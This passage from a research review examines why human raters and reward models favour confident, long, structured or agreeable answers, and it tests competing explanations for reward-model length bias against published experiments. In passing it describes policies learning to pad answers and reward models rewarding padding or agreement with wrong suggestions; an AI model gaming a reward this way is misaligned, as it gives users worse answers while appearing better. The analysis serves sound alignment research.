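Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a *normative assumption* is needed, meaning a premise about what people want or how they reason that cannot be learned from observation. They point out that people often agree about when someone else is irrational, which suggests that people share such premises.

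Additional observations become informative once we make a premise of this kind. Suppose one rater values a correct answer at 2 points and doesn't care about tone. She thinks a confident answer has an 80% chance of being correct and a hedged one 60%, so she values the confident answer 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 points more and picks it 60% of the time. Another rater thinks both are equally likely to be correct but values the confident tone at 0.4 points, so she also picks the confident answer 60% of the time, and a researcher can't tell the two raters apart from their labels. If the researcher shows them that both answers are correct, the first rater will pick the confident answer only 50% of the time, while the second will still pick it 60% of the time.

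Researchers could also ask raters how likely each answer is to be correct, have them choose again after trying the advice, or charge them for extra detail. Each method still relies on the premise that an informed choice represents a person better than an uninformed one. Most people would accept that premise when the missing information is that the yeast is dead. It is less obvious that a rater's opinion of an answer's length after reading it should override the opinion she had when she began.

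### Confident answers

Psychologists call the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often the *confidence heuristic*. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) had college students assess two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, meaning the stated probabilities roughly matched how often the stocks rose, and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments, and two thirds would rather have hired that one, according to Wake Forest University (2001). Confidence also affected how many correct calls students thought an adviser had made, and that belief was associated with their preference, so at least part of the preference was a judgment about accuracy.

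Sah and colleagues tested how people's preference for confident advisers changes when they learn whether the advice was right. Participants, mostly students, estimated strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, with help from a fictional adviser. Some advisers were on average 95% sure of their estimates and others 30% sure, and the researchers varied accuracy independently of confidence. In the second of two studies, with 377 participants, one group found out after each photograph whether the adviser had been right, and another never did. Participants then rated the adviser's credibility on a five-point scale.

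| What participants learned about the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.54 | 3.20 |
| The adviser was right every time | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| The adviser was wrong every time | 2.39 | 2.98 |

Without feedback, participants rated confident advisers higher whether or not they were accurate. They also moved their estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's, but only 60% of the way towards an unsure one's. With feedback, a confident adviser who was wrong got the lowest rating of all. Each participant was randomly assigned to one condition, so feedback is the likely cause of the reversal, though the table doesn't show anyone changing their mind.

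A third group could give up a lottery ticket to get feedback, up to five times. Participants with an unsure adviser did so 1.58 times on average, and those with a confident adviser 0.63 times. Participants therefore checked less often on the advisers whose errors were most likely to mislead them.

Hosking and colleagues found a similar problem with answers from language models. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to be cautious, be assertive or use no particular style. Crowd workers marked errors, and the three researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

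| Style of the answers | Factual errors: crowd workers | Factual errors: researchers | Misstated the prompt: crowd workers | Misstated the prompt: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No set style | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors in them and the crowd workers reported fewer. In assertive answers, crowd workers reported factual errors less than a tenth as often as the researchers did. Cautious answers were often shorter, which may explain why they contained fewer false claims, but not why crowd workers reported more errors in them than in assertive answers.

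The researchers checked only 300 answers across five styles, so each rate is based on at most about 60 answers. They also knew what they expected to find and describe their own ratings as not strictly unbiased. Two of the five styles varied the complexity of the language instead of the tone, and crowd workers reported factual errors at about the same rate in simple answers (5.1%) as in complex ones (4.4%). Their leniency towards assertive answers therefore did not extend to every impressive style.

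Raters who scored overall quality gave higher scores to answers that others rated as assertive, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish the direction of causation, since good answers may also come across as assertive. In a separate experiment on other answers, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals did. When raters had to look for errors before giving a score, their scores were more closely related to nearly every kind of error. Of the two best models, Falcon 40B led MPT 30B by 3.79 to 3.76 among raters who only scored quality, but MPT led by 3.77 to 3.66 among those who checked for errors first. Falcon's lead was tiny, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the claim that checking for errors changes which answers raters prefer.

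Thinking longer may not correct the error if the person learns nothing new. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims with the help of explanations or retrieved text. The time they took had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.10), and their confidence in their wrong judgments averaged above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), an experiment with 1,364 participants, people who answered slowly were also about as accurate as those who answered quickly. Those who saw a model's answer and its stated confidence became about 16 percentage points more confident but only about 8 points more accurate.

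Some people discount confidence without being told the outcome. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers judged moderately confident advisers to be more expert than highly confident ones. The effect disappeared when the situation suggested that near-certain forecasts were possible. This is some evidence about reflective preferences, but a difference between reflective thinkers and others doesn't show that everyone would reach the same view on reflection.

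Relying on confidence can also help people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024), models explained their answers with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure", and participants estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The wording strongly affected their estimates. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability of being right, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

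For factual questions, the evidence supports treating a preference for confident wrong answers as an error, because the preference depends on believing the answers are accurate and reverses when people learn the truth. The evidence doesn't support penalising confidence in general. Participants in Sah and colleagues' studies rated confident, accurate advisers at least as highly as unsure, accurate ones, and significantly higher in the first study. People seem to want confidence that matches accuracy, but raters who can't check an answer can't express that preference in a label.

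### Long answers

Length can also make people believe an answer is correct. Steyvers and colleagues tested this with 179 participants, who each judged a model's answers to 40 multiple-choice or trivia questions. The answer to each question stayed the same while the explanation varied. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", in about nine words.

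Participants were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with none, and most confident in one with a long explanation. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the probability that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. This probability was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. Since people in a related experiment already overestimated the accuracy of answers with ordinary explanations, the added confidence was probably unwarranted.

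The participants knew too little to check the answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they accepted the model's choice 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations shallowly and used length as a cue to accuracy. They relate this to research on persuasion, including a 1984 paper in which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguish a central route, where people weigh the arguments, from a peripheral route, where they rely on cues such as the number of arguments. They also cite a more recent experiment in which readers found longer peer reviews more persuasive even when the reviews contained no additional information.

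These findings are evidence against one reason for preferring longer answers, the belief that they are more likely to be correct. They don't show that the preference is a mistake overall, because participants estimated whether an answer was correct and didn't say which version they would rather receive. An explanation can help a reader understand why a correct answer is correct even if it wouldn't help her detect a wrong one.

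Other evidence suggests that people want detail for its own sake, up to a point. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. When rating helpfulness, Wu and Aji's experts favored longer answers more strongly than their crowd workers did. Experts should be less likely to mistake length for accuracy, so that mistake doesn't seem to be the only source of the preference.

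None of these studies followed readers to find out whether they used the extra detail or later wished they had been given less. So the evidence that the preference is a mistake is weaker for length than for confidence, and for length it covers only the part of the preference that comes from overestimating the answer's accuracy. Developers could estimate that part by having raters compare long and short answers with and without proof that both are correct. If the longer answer won 60% of comparisons without the proof and 57% with it, about 30% of the preference, measured in log-odds, would come from the belief about accuracy. The rest could be a taste for detail or a habit, and to tell which, developers would have to ask readers again after they had used the answers.

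## How reward learning can strengthen a weak cue

A reward model can favour longer answers more than its raters did, even if the raters ignored length. Researchers often attribute this to "overfitting", a word that covers three mechanisms that respond differently to more data and better models. The model may overfit in the strict sense, by fitting accidents of a small or noisy sample. It may rely on length because length is easier to extract from the text than quality. Or it may judge quality too noisily, so that length becomes useful evidence of quality.

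### Overfitting

Suppose raters don't care whether an answer contains a semicolon. In 100 pairs where only one answer has a semicolon, the one with the semicolon might still win 55 times by luck. For a cue with no effect, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 2/√n, where n is the number of pairs. That is 0.2 with 100 pairs and 0.02 with 10,000. At the usual 5% significance level, about one irrelevant cue in 20 will seem to matter, and a large reward model can pick up many cues. Random errors by raters create more chance patterns for the model to fit.

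If overfitting to chance patterns alone caused length bias, some reward models would favour short answers, and retraining on a new sample would often reverse the bias. Overfitting is therefore a better explanation for erratic biases than for a consistent preference for long answers.

Too little data can, however, push a model in a consistent direction when many weak features predict the same class. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino and colleagues trained simple classifiers on simulated data with two equally common classes. Two features were strong predictors of the class, and many others were weak predictors of one particular class. The best possible classifier would choose each class half the time. The trained classifiers gave the weak features too much weight, and these errors added up to a bias towards the class those features predicted. The bias shrank as the training set grew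 from 100 to 1,000 examples. In a reward model, the weak features might be extra paragraphs, examples and connecting words, which are all associated with longer responses.

### Ease of learning

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the correct label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. A shortcut is a feature that is more available but less predictive than another.

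The researchers generated data in which a core feature indicated the right class 90% of the time and a shortcut did so at most 90% of the time. They hid both features in a list of 100 numbers and put the shortcut on a larger scale to make it more available. Because the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier might use the shortcut somewhat. They therefore defined bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it.

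When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. If one feature was available enough relative to the other, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. Linear models showed little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a bias, and deeper networks were more biased.

A theoretical analysis of very wide networks with one hidden layer gives a simple condition. Under several approximations, the network depends more on the shortcut when

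$$a_s \mu_s > a_c \mu_c,$$

where a is a feature's scale and μ increases with its predictivity. The subscripts s and c stand for shortcut and core. A feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. The less reliable feature therefore wins once its scale is about 24% larger. In a linear network, scale makes no such difference.

Hermann and colleagues found a similar bias with photographs of birds against land or water backgrounds. As the background predicted the type of bird more reliably, the network's errors on birds shown against the less usual background for their type rose much faster than those of the best possible classifier. Shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on those birds.

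Length and bullet points may similarly be more available to a reward model than correctness. But these experiments didn't include language models, and availability is hard to measure. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing accounts of what makes a feature simple, including one based on whether a linear classifier can extract it before training. In practice, availability also depends on predictivity. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut's measured availability increased with its correlation with the correct label.

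### A noisy reading of quality

A reward model can also give length extra weight when it is fitted correctly. Suppose raters care only about an answer's quality, q, and better answers tend to be longer. Let q and length, ℓ, each have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. From the text, the model gets only a noisy reading of quality, x, which equals q plus random noise that has variance s² and is unrelated to q or ℓ.

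The model's score is a weighted sum, r = ax + bℓ, with weights that make it the best linear prediction of q. At the best weights, the remaining error, q − r, has no correlation with x or ℓ, because otherwise a change in the weights would reduce it. This gives two equations:

$$(1+s^2)\,a + \rho\, b = 1, \qquad \rho\, a + b = \rho.$$

Their solution is

$$a = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1+s^2-\rho^2}, \qquad b = \frac{\rho s^2}{1+s^2-\rho^2}.$$

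The table uses a correlation of 0.3. Its last two columns show how much of the variation in quality the score captures with and without length.

| Noise variance s² | Weight on the quality reading | Weight on length | Variation captured with length | Variation captured without length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 37.5% | 33.3% |
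| 10 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 16.6% | 9.1% |

If two answers have the same noisy reading, the longer one is probably better, because longer answers usually are. Using length therefore improves the model's predictions for answers like those in the training data. But when s² is 2, padding an answer by one standard deviation without improving it raises its score by 0.21. The label tilt is zero, so this is an introduced bias.

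The same mechanism can amplify a real preference. If raters give one standard deviation of length a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for one standard deviation of quality, the learned weight on length becomes 0.1 + 0.21 = 0.31, about three times the raters' own. With a noise variance of 0.1, the learned weight would be 0.13.

More data doesn't remove the extra weight, because the number of labels doesn't appear in the formula. More labels only bring the estimate closer to 0.21. If raters reported quality directly, an estimate from 100 answers would typically be off by about 0.08, and one from 10,000 answers by about 0.008. A better reading of quality does remove the extra weight, as the table shows, and so does a sample in which length and quality are unrelated.

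Real labels record choices instead of quality scores. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to those choices would shrink both weights by roughly the same factor, leaving their ratio about the same.

The second equation also shows why a simple audit can miss the problem. Its left side is the covariance between score and length, its right side is the covariance between quality and length, and the two are equal at every level of noise. A developer who compared these overall associations would find that the model matches the raters exactly, even though only the model rewards padding.

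Lamparth and colleagues use the many-cue form of this calculation to define how much a reward model relies on each cue. They point out that the result depends on which answers the developer measures. During training, a policy may learn to make answers longer without making them better. This weakens the correlation that justified the weight on length, but the weight does not change if the reward model is fixed.

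If raters who can't check an answer treat its length as evidence of quality, their labels will favor longer answers, and a reward model whose own estimates of quality are noisy could add to that bias.

### Predictions that separate the mechanisms

| Change to training | Overfitting | Ease of learning | Noisy reading of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| More labels of the same kind | Bias fades | Bias may fade as the model meets more exceptions | Bias stays |
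| Stronger backbone | Bias may grow or fade | Bias fades if quality becomes easier to extract | Bias fades |
| Stronger regularisation | Bias fades | Bias may grow | Bias may grow or fade |
| Fewer random errors in the labels | Bias fades | Little change | Little change relative to the weight on quality |
| Retraining on a fresh sample | Direction often changes | Direction stays the same | Direction stays the same |

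Regularisation limits how closely a model can fit its training data, often by penalising large weights. It reduces overfitting, but it can also make the model rely more on cues that need only small weights.

In the linear example, a penalty of λ(a² + b²) has the same effect on the weights as adding λ to the variance of both x and ℓ. With a good reading of quality (s² = 0.1), setting λ to 1 lowers the weight on quality from 0.90 to 0.46 and raises the weight on length from 0.03 to 0.08. With a poor reading (s² = 2), the same penalty lowers the weight on quality from 0.31 to 0.24 and the weight on length from 0.21 to 0.11. If length bias persists under stronger regularisation, a developer therefore has evidence against overfitting, but can't tell which of the other two mechanisms is responsible.

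A reward model might rely on length because length is easier to learn than quality, or because its backbone can extract only a noisy measure of quality from the text. In the first case, the same network could represent a better rule, but training found the length rule first. Longer training, or more pairs in which the shorter answer is better, might then lead it to the better rule. In the second case, longer training won't help. Researchers could test which explanation is right by training a separate simple classifier to predict quality from the reward model's internal states. If its predictions were much better than the reward model's scores, the information was available but the reward model didn't use it.

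### Evidence from image classifiers

Researchers have tested related predictions on image classifiers, where they can control which cues go with which labels. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first measure of bias amplification for models that predict several related labels. In one collection of photographs, men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking pictures used for training, but in only 16% of the model's predictions. Across all activities, the more common gender's share was on average 5 percentage points higher in the predictions than in the training pictures, and about 7 points higher for activities in which one gender made up more than 70%.

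Some of this amplification came from turning scores into yes-or-no verdicts, as with the commercial file of American voters. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) reanalysed predictions from the same 2017 study for a second collection of images, where the measured amplification was 0.040. The model had labelled 75.6% of the images as showing a man, but the true figure was 71.2%. Moving the cut-off so that the model predicted the right share of men reduced the amplification to 0.001.

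Wang and Russakovsky's own experiment is closer to the noisy-reading mechanism. They trained models to identify objects and a person's gender, then repeated the training with the people partly or fully masked. When the models had less direct evidence of gender, they relied more on objects that usually appeared with men or with women. This form of amplification rose from 0.027 with the original images to 0.043 with partial masks and 0.049 with full masks. Only the difference between the original and fully masked images was larger than the uncertainty across five training runs.

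They also found that retraining a model with a different random starting point could change its bias considerably while hardly affecting its accuracy. A difference in length bias between two reward models could arise the same way, so researchers need several training runs before attributing it to the data or the backbone.

Hall and colleagues tested how task difficulty affects amplification. They sorted everyday images into two arbitrary classes and inverted a larger share of the images in one class than in the other. A network could easily detect inversion but had more trouble recognising an image's class. In one experiment, inversion alone predicted the correct class 80% of the time.

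The networks amplified this link most strongly early in training. They quickly became accurate on images where inversion pointed to the right class, and learned the exceptions much more slowly. Amplification then declined, before rising slightly near the end. When Hall and colleagues instead trained the network to predict inversion, with the content of the image as the misleading cue, early training weakened the bias.

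In another test, they blended an image that determined the class with a second image that served as a cue associated with it, and varied how visible each was. The networks weakened the bias when the cue was faint and began to amplify it once the cue was more visible than the image they had to classify. Ease of learning and a noisy reading both predict this pattern. The decline during training points to ease of learning, because the network could evidently extract the class but took longer to learn it.

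Developers often train reward models for one pass through the data, so they might stop while the model still relies mainly on an easy cue. The comparison with Hall and colleagues' networks is imperfect, because those networks learned the task from images alone, whereas a reward model's backbone has already learned much about language.

Hall and colleagues' results show that neither changing model size nor adding regularisation is a reliable remedy. Amplification was lowest at an intermediate capacity. They suggest that small or heavily regularised networks rely on the easy cue because they can't extract much else, while large networks can recognise the class but also use the cue to become more confident. Limiting amplification also required a penalty on large weights nearly three times as strong as the one that gave the best accuracy.

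Amplification was lower with very small training sets, and it also fell once training sets grew beyond a certain size. Hall and colleagues think the networks with the least data fitted accidental patterns and failed to learn the link with inversion, so they couldn't exaggerate it. This is further evidence against overfitting as a general explanation for amplification. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Subramonian and colleagues later showed mathematically, for a form of regularised regression, that many parameters can amplify bias and that a larger model doesn't necessarily remove it.

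All these experiments used images with a correct label, and Hall and colleagues counted only the networks' top predictions. The experiments show that the mechanisms can operate, but not how much each mechanism contributes to a reward model's preference for long answers.

### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) provide the most direct evidence on reward models in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*. They used PRISM (about 58,000 preference pairs) and an English-language part of Community Alignment (about 137,000). For each data set, they trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets, and all the pairs from one user were included or left out together.

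For every pair, the researchers compared the average probability the models gave to the user's choice when the pair was in the training data and when it wasn't. The difference measures how much the models memorised that choice. If the average was 0.9 with the pair in the training data and 0.3 without it, the score would be 0.6.

The models predicted most unseen choices well, and heavily memorised pairs were rare. Verhoeven and colleagues then used 84 features of the answers, and information about the users and models, to find out which pairs the models had memorised.

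The models tended to predict the user's choice without having seen it when the user had chosen the longer or more complex answer, but often had to memorise it when the user had chosen the simpler one. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs included some where the user had chosen a very short answer, sometimes a single word. The models also tended to predict that users would choose an answer that complied with the request, and had to memorise cases where users preferred a refusal.

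Overfitting doesn't explain this pattern well. A bias caused by a chance link between length and choices would have helped mainly on the training pairs and failed on new ones, but the preference for length mattered more on unseen pairs. The model memorised individual choices in the training data, which hid the bias there, so a developer who tested only on those pairs would underestimate it.

Verhoeven and colleagues say the models overgeneralise from length, but memorisation alone can't establish that the models amplified the users' preference for longer answers. Suppose users choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and a reward model copies this exactly, giving the longer answer a 60% probability in unseen pairs. If training on a pair raises the probability of the user's actual choice to 80%, the increase is 20 points when the user chose the longer answer and 40 points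 when the user chose the shorter one. The model would show more memorisation for pairs where the user chose the shorter answer, even though it had copied the users' preference exactly.

Another finding, from PRISM, fits the noisy-reading mechanism better. Which language model had written an answer was one of the strongest influences on the reward models, and the reward models tended to favour the same language models that people favoured. A language model's style is useful evidence about quality if better models tend to write that way, but misleading when a usually worse model gives the better answer. The reward models did much worse on those exceptions when they hadn't trained on them.

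The reward models also memorised details of how the researchers collected the data. In Community Alignment, they were much worse at predicting the choices of users with at most a secondary education when they had not trained on data from those users. Nearly all these users came from a second round of recruitment designed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or in the topics discussed that would explain the result.

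The models memorised pairs in which users had strongly preferred one answer. The researchers had expected a good reward model to learn these obvious choices as general rules and memorise the difficult ones. However, widening the gap between the two answers' scores still reduces the loss when the model already ranks them correctly. For PRISM, the training method explicitly used the strength of each user's preference, which may explain part of this result. But the models trained on Community Alignment showed the same pattern without direct access to that information.

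Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment with a larger backbone from the same family. The measures for individual pairs correlated strongly with the original ones and led to the same conclusions. The results are therefore less likely to be peculiar to one small model, but a strong correlation doesn't show that the effect of length stayed the same size. Under the noisy-reading mechanism, the effect should be smaller only if the larger backbone judges quality better.

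The memorisation scores are imprecise because only five models were used to estimate how each pair fares when left out of training, and Verhoeven and colleagues describe their findings as associations, not causes. They also trained every model on about the same share of the data, so the results don't show whether the preference for length fades with more labels. Testing that would require training reward models on increasing numbers of labels, with weaker and stronger backbones, and measuring the reward gap for length on counterfactual pairs each time.

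## Trained reward models compared with human judgments

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with human raters on the same pairs of answers, edited to vary length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness or agreement with the user. On average, the reward models and the majority of raters favoured different answers in 39.4% of cases.

### Five cues

The researchers used 100 questions for each cue. The length, structure and jargon questions were single sentences from Chatbot Arena. The agreement questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the vagueness questions asked about research on language technology. GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote the answer twice, as in RATE, to produce one version with more of the cue and one with less.

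Three crowd workers compared each pair, gave written reasons and could declare a tie. Judging vagueness required expert knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs. The four reward models had 2 billion to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same public data set, Skywork.

| Cue | Pairs in which most raters chose the version with more of it | Pairs in which the reward models scored that version higher |
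|---|---|---|
| Structure | About the same as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much lower than the reward models | About 61% |
| Agreement | About 50% | Slightly lower than the raters |

Reward models seem to have learned their preference for structured responses from human raters. People and reward models favoured the list-like version equally often, and they disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. But this doesn't establish that their preferences were equally strong. The published instruction for removing structure also repeats the one for removing agreeable language. If the researchers used it as printed, the two versions may differ in tone as well as layout.

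For length and vagueness, the reward models' scores favor the opposite of what people prefer, which fits the definition of an introduced bias. The result for jargon is more ambiguous. The reward models scored the jargon-heavy version higher in slightly under half of the pairs, so by this measure they had almost no preference about jargon, while most people rejected it. Bharadwaj and colleagues treat this as over-reliance on jargon, but the models may equally have failed to learn people's dislike of it.

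The reward models favoured agreeable answers slightly less often than the human raters did, while the AI judges in the same study favoured them far more often. This is evidence against the idea that reward learning always exaggerates sycophancy. However, the reward models and the raters disagreed on 40.6% of these pairs, not much better than the 50% expected by chance, so they often favoured agreement in different pairs. The test covers only an agreeable manner on matters of opinion, so its results may not carry over to false beliefs about facts.

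Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly having more of a cue correlates with a response being preferred. The average correlation over the five cues was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. They describe the cues as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, but this ignores that the correlations have opposite signs. The average for people also combines a positive correlation for structure with negative ones for other cues, so it doesn't show that people generally dislike surface cues.

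### Who labelled the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same cues in 2,500 pairs of answers from the training data. When only one answer was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. They attribute these choices to human annotators and conclude that ordinary training turns subtle patterns in the data into stronger, misaligned preferences.

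However, most of the labels did not come from people. The table describes the first version of the data, as reported in *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024).

| Source of the pairs | Number of pairs | Share | What determined the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | 72.6% | The scores of another reward model, ArmoRM |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | People's scores for helpfulness |
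| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | A rule that favours refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones |

Liu and colleagues also list WildGuardMix as human-labelled, but they created its preference pairs by applying the rule. The four reward models were trained on a second version of the full dataset, which omits about 5,000 Magpie pairs because their prompts overlapped with a benchmark. In that version, people's helpfulness scores therefore determined the choice in only about 9% of pairs. If the 2,500 pairs were a random sample, about 235 of them had labels based on those scores.

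The figures of 65.5% and 54.4% are therefore mainly evidence about ArmoRM's preferences. If the trained models favor lists, they may have learned this from ArmoRM. ArmoRM's own preference may have come from its raters or arisen in training. The study can't separate these steps.

ArmoRM's labels can also exaggerate its preferences before the next model begins training. In the Magpie data set, ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer was labelled as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. The label is the same whether the scores are close or far apart, so, as with majority votes, a model that fits the labels well may learn a larger gap than ArmoRM had.

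The training questions also differed from the test questions. Half of the selected Magpie pairs were about mathematics and 14% were about coding, where technical terms are often necessary. The test used short questions from Chatbot Arena. A reward model could have correctly learned that good answers in mathematics tend to use technical language, and then favored technical language where readers wanted plain English.

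Length is harder to explain this way. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the correlation between length and being chosen was about the same in the training labels as among the people who judged the edited pairs, who usually rejected the longer version. The same was true of vagueness. ArmoRM's labels are therefore not an obvious source of the reward models' preference for long or vague answers. However, these correlations don't control for quality. OffsetBias, for example, includes, by design, rejected answers that look good but contain errors, and such pairs could hide a preference for length in the other labels.

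### How well the reversals hold up

Counting wins can make a small preference look large, but it can't reverse the typical preference. If a reward model scores the longer version higher in 60% of pairs, its median score difference favours the longer version, although a few large differences could still make the average favour the shorter one.

The human figures have a similar problem because they count majority votes. Suppose each rater has a probability p of choosing the longer version. The majority of three independent raters chooses it with probability 3p² − 2p³, so counting majorities understates the individual share by

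$$p - (3p^2 - 2p^3) = p(1-p)(1-2p).$$

This is at most 0.096 for any p. Leaving ties aside, individual raters therefore chose the longer version at most about 43% of the time and the jargon-heavy version at most about 31% of the time, which means they disfavored both, as the majority votes did.

The raters' answers were noisy, though. Only 89 of the 100 length pairs produced a clear majority, and the published agreement rate implies that all three raters agreed on only 14 of them. Three raters choosing at random between the two versions would all agree on a quarter of pairs, though the option of declaring a tie makes full agreement rarer. A reward model that always favoured the shorter version, which the majority usually preferred, would still disagree with the majority on 33.7% of pairs. The headline disagreement rate of 39.4% therefore includes a good deal of disagreement that no consistent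 preference about length could remove.

The evidence that people disliked the longer versions is stronger than the evidence that the reward models scored them higher. With 89 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the human share favoring the longer versions, 33.7%, is clearly below half. The reward models' share of 60.1% is only just distinguishable from half if the four models' results on a pair count as one observation, a cautious assumption because the models were trained on the same data. The 26-point gap between people and models is too large to attribute to chance.

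The edits may also have changed the answers' quality. If GPT-4o made an answer worse by padding it, people could have rejected it for being worse while the reward models didn't detect the difference. That would explain why the models didn't score the longer version lower, but not why they scored it higher. To do that, they must have rewarded length or something the edits added along with it, such as extra detail.

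Editing an answer to make it vaguer can easily change other features too. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the specific answer is continuous prose, while the vague one is a series of labelled points, so reward models that strongly favour structure might prefer the vague answer because of its layout. The human judgments on vagueness are also less independent than the others, because they came from people who had designed the study and regarded a preference for vague scientific answers as a clear flaw.

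The reversals are good evidence that these reward models weight something in the edited pairs differently from the crowd workers who judged those pairs. They don't establish that reward learning reversed the preferences of the people who labelled its training data, because most of the labels didn't come directly from people, and the rest came from people other than these crowd workers. A stricter test would train a reward model on individual human labels and then have the same raters judge the counterfactual pairs.

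### Retraining against the cues

Bharadwaj and colleagues next tried to remove the biases. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given cue, used GPT-4o to add the cue to the rejected answer, and left the chosen answer unchanged. A reward model that already scored the chosen answer far higher would learn little from such a pair unless the cue had raised the rejected answer's score.

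Between 500 and 1,000 new pairs per cue were enough to reduce the models' average disagreement with the raters' majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, stayed about the same. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Cue | Change in how often the models favoured the cue | Change in disagreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
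| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Agreement | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Disagreement between the models and people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement. Both increases could be due to chance, but they are what one would expect from training a model to dislike cues it had favoured no more often than people did. The models also moved towards shorter answers, but disagreement for length barely fell, so much of the movement must have been on pairs where people preferred the longer answer.

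The retraining doesn't show where the original biases came from, because examples that penalise a cue can weaken a model's preference for it whether or not the model learned that preference from people. The new pairs reduced the models' preference for vagueness, which people disliked, and probably also their preference for structure, which people also liked.

### Stronger models that penalise long answers

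Newer reward models have similar problems, although the evidence includes no comparison with people. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public models. Four of them, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI, were at or near the top of RewardBench 2. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small backbone. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes training data that people and language models selected together, so even comparing those three models with people would not show directly whether they had copied their raters.

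Fein and colleagues tested for length bias with school mathematics problems, whose answers are clearly right or wrong. They compared wrong solutions of about 184 words with correct ones of about 171 words, and then with padded versions of the correct solutions that averaged 477 words. They also used several sets of factual and reasoning questions to test how the models respond to hedging and to users' suggestions.

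| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Padded correct answer beats wrong one | Loss of accuracy when the correct answer is hedged | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% | 89.3% |
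| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% | 84.0% |

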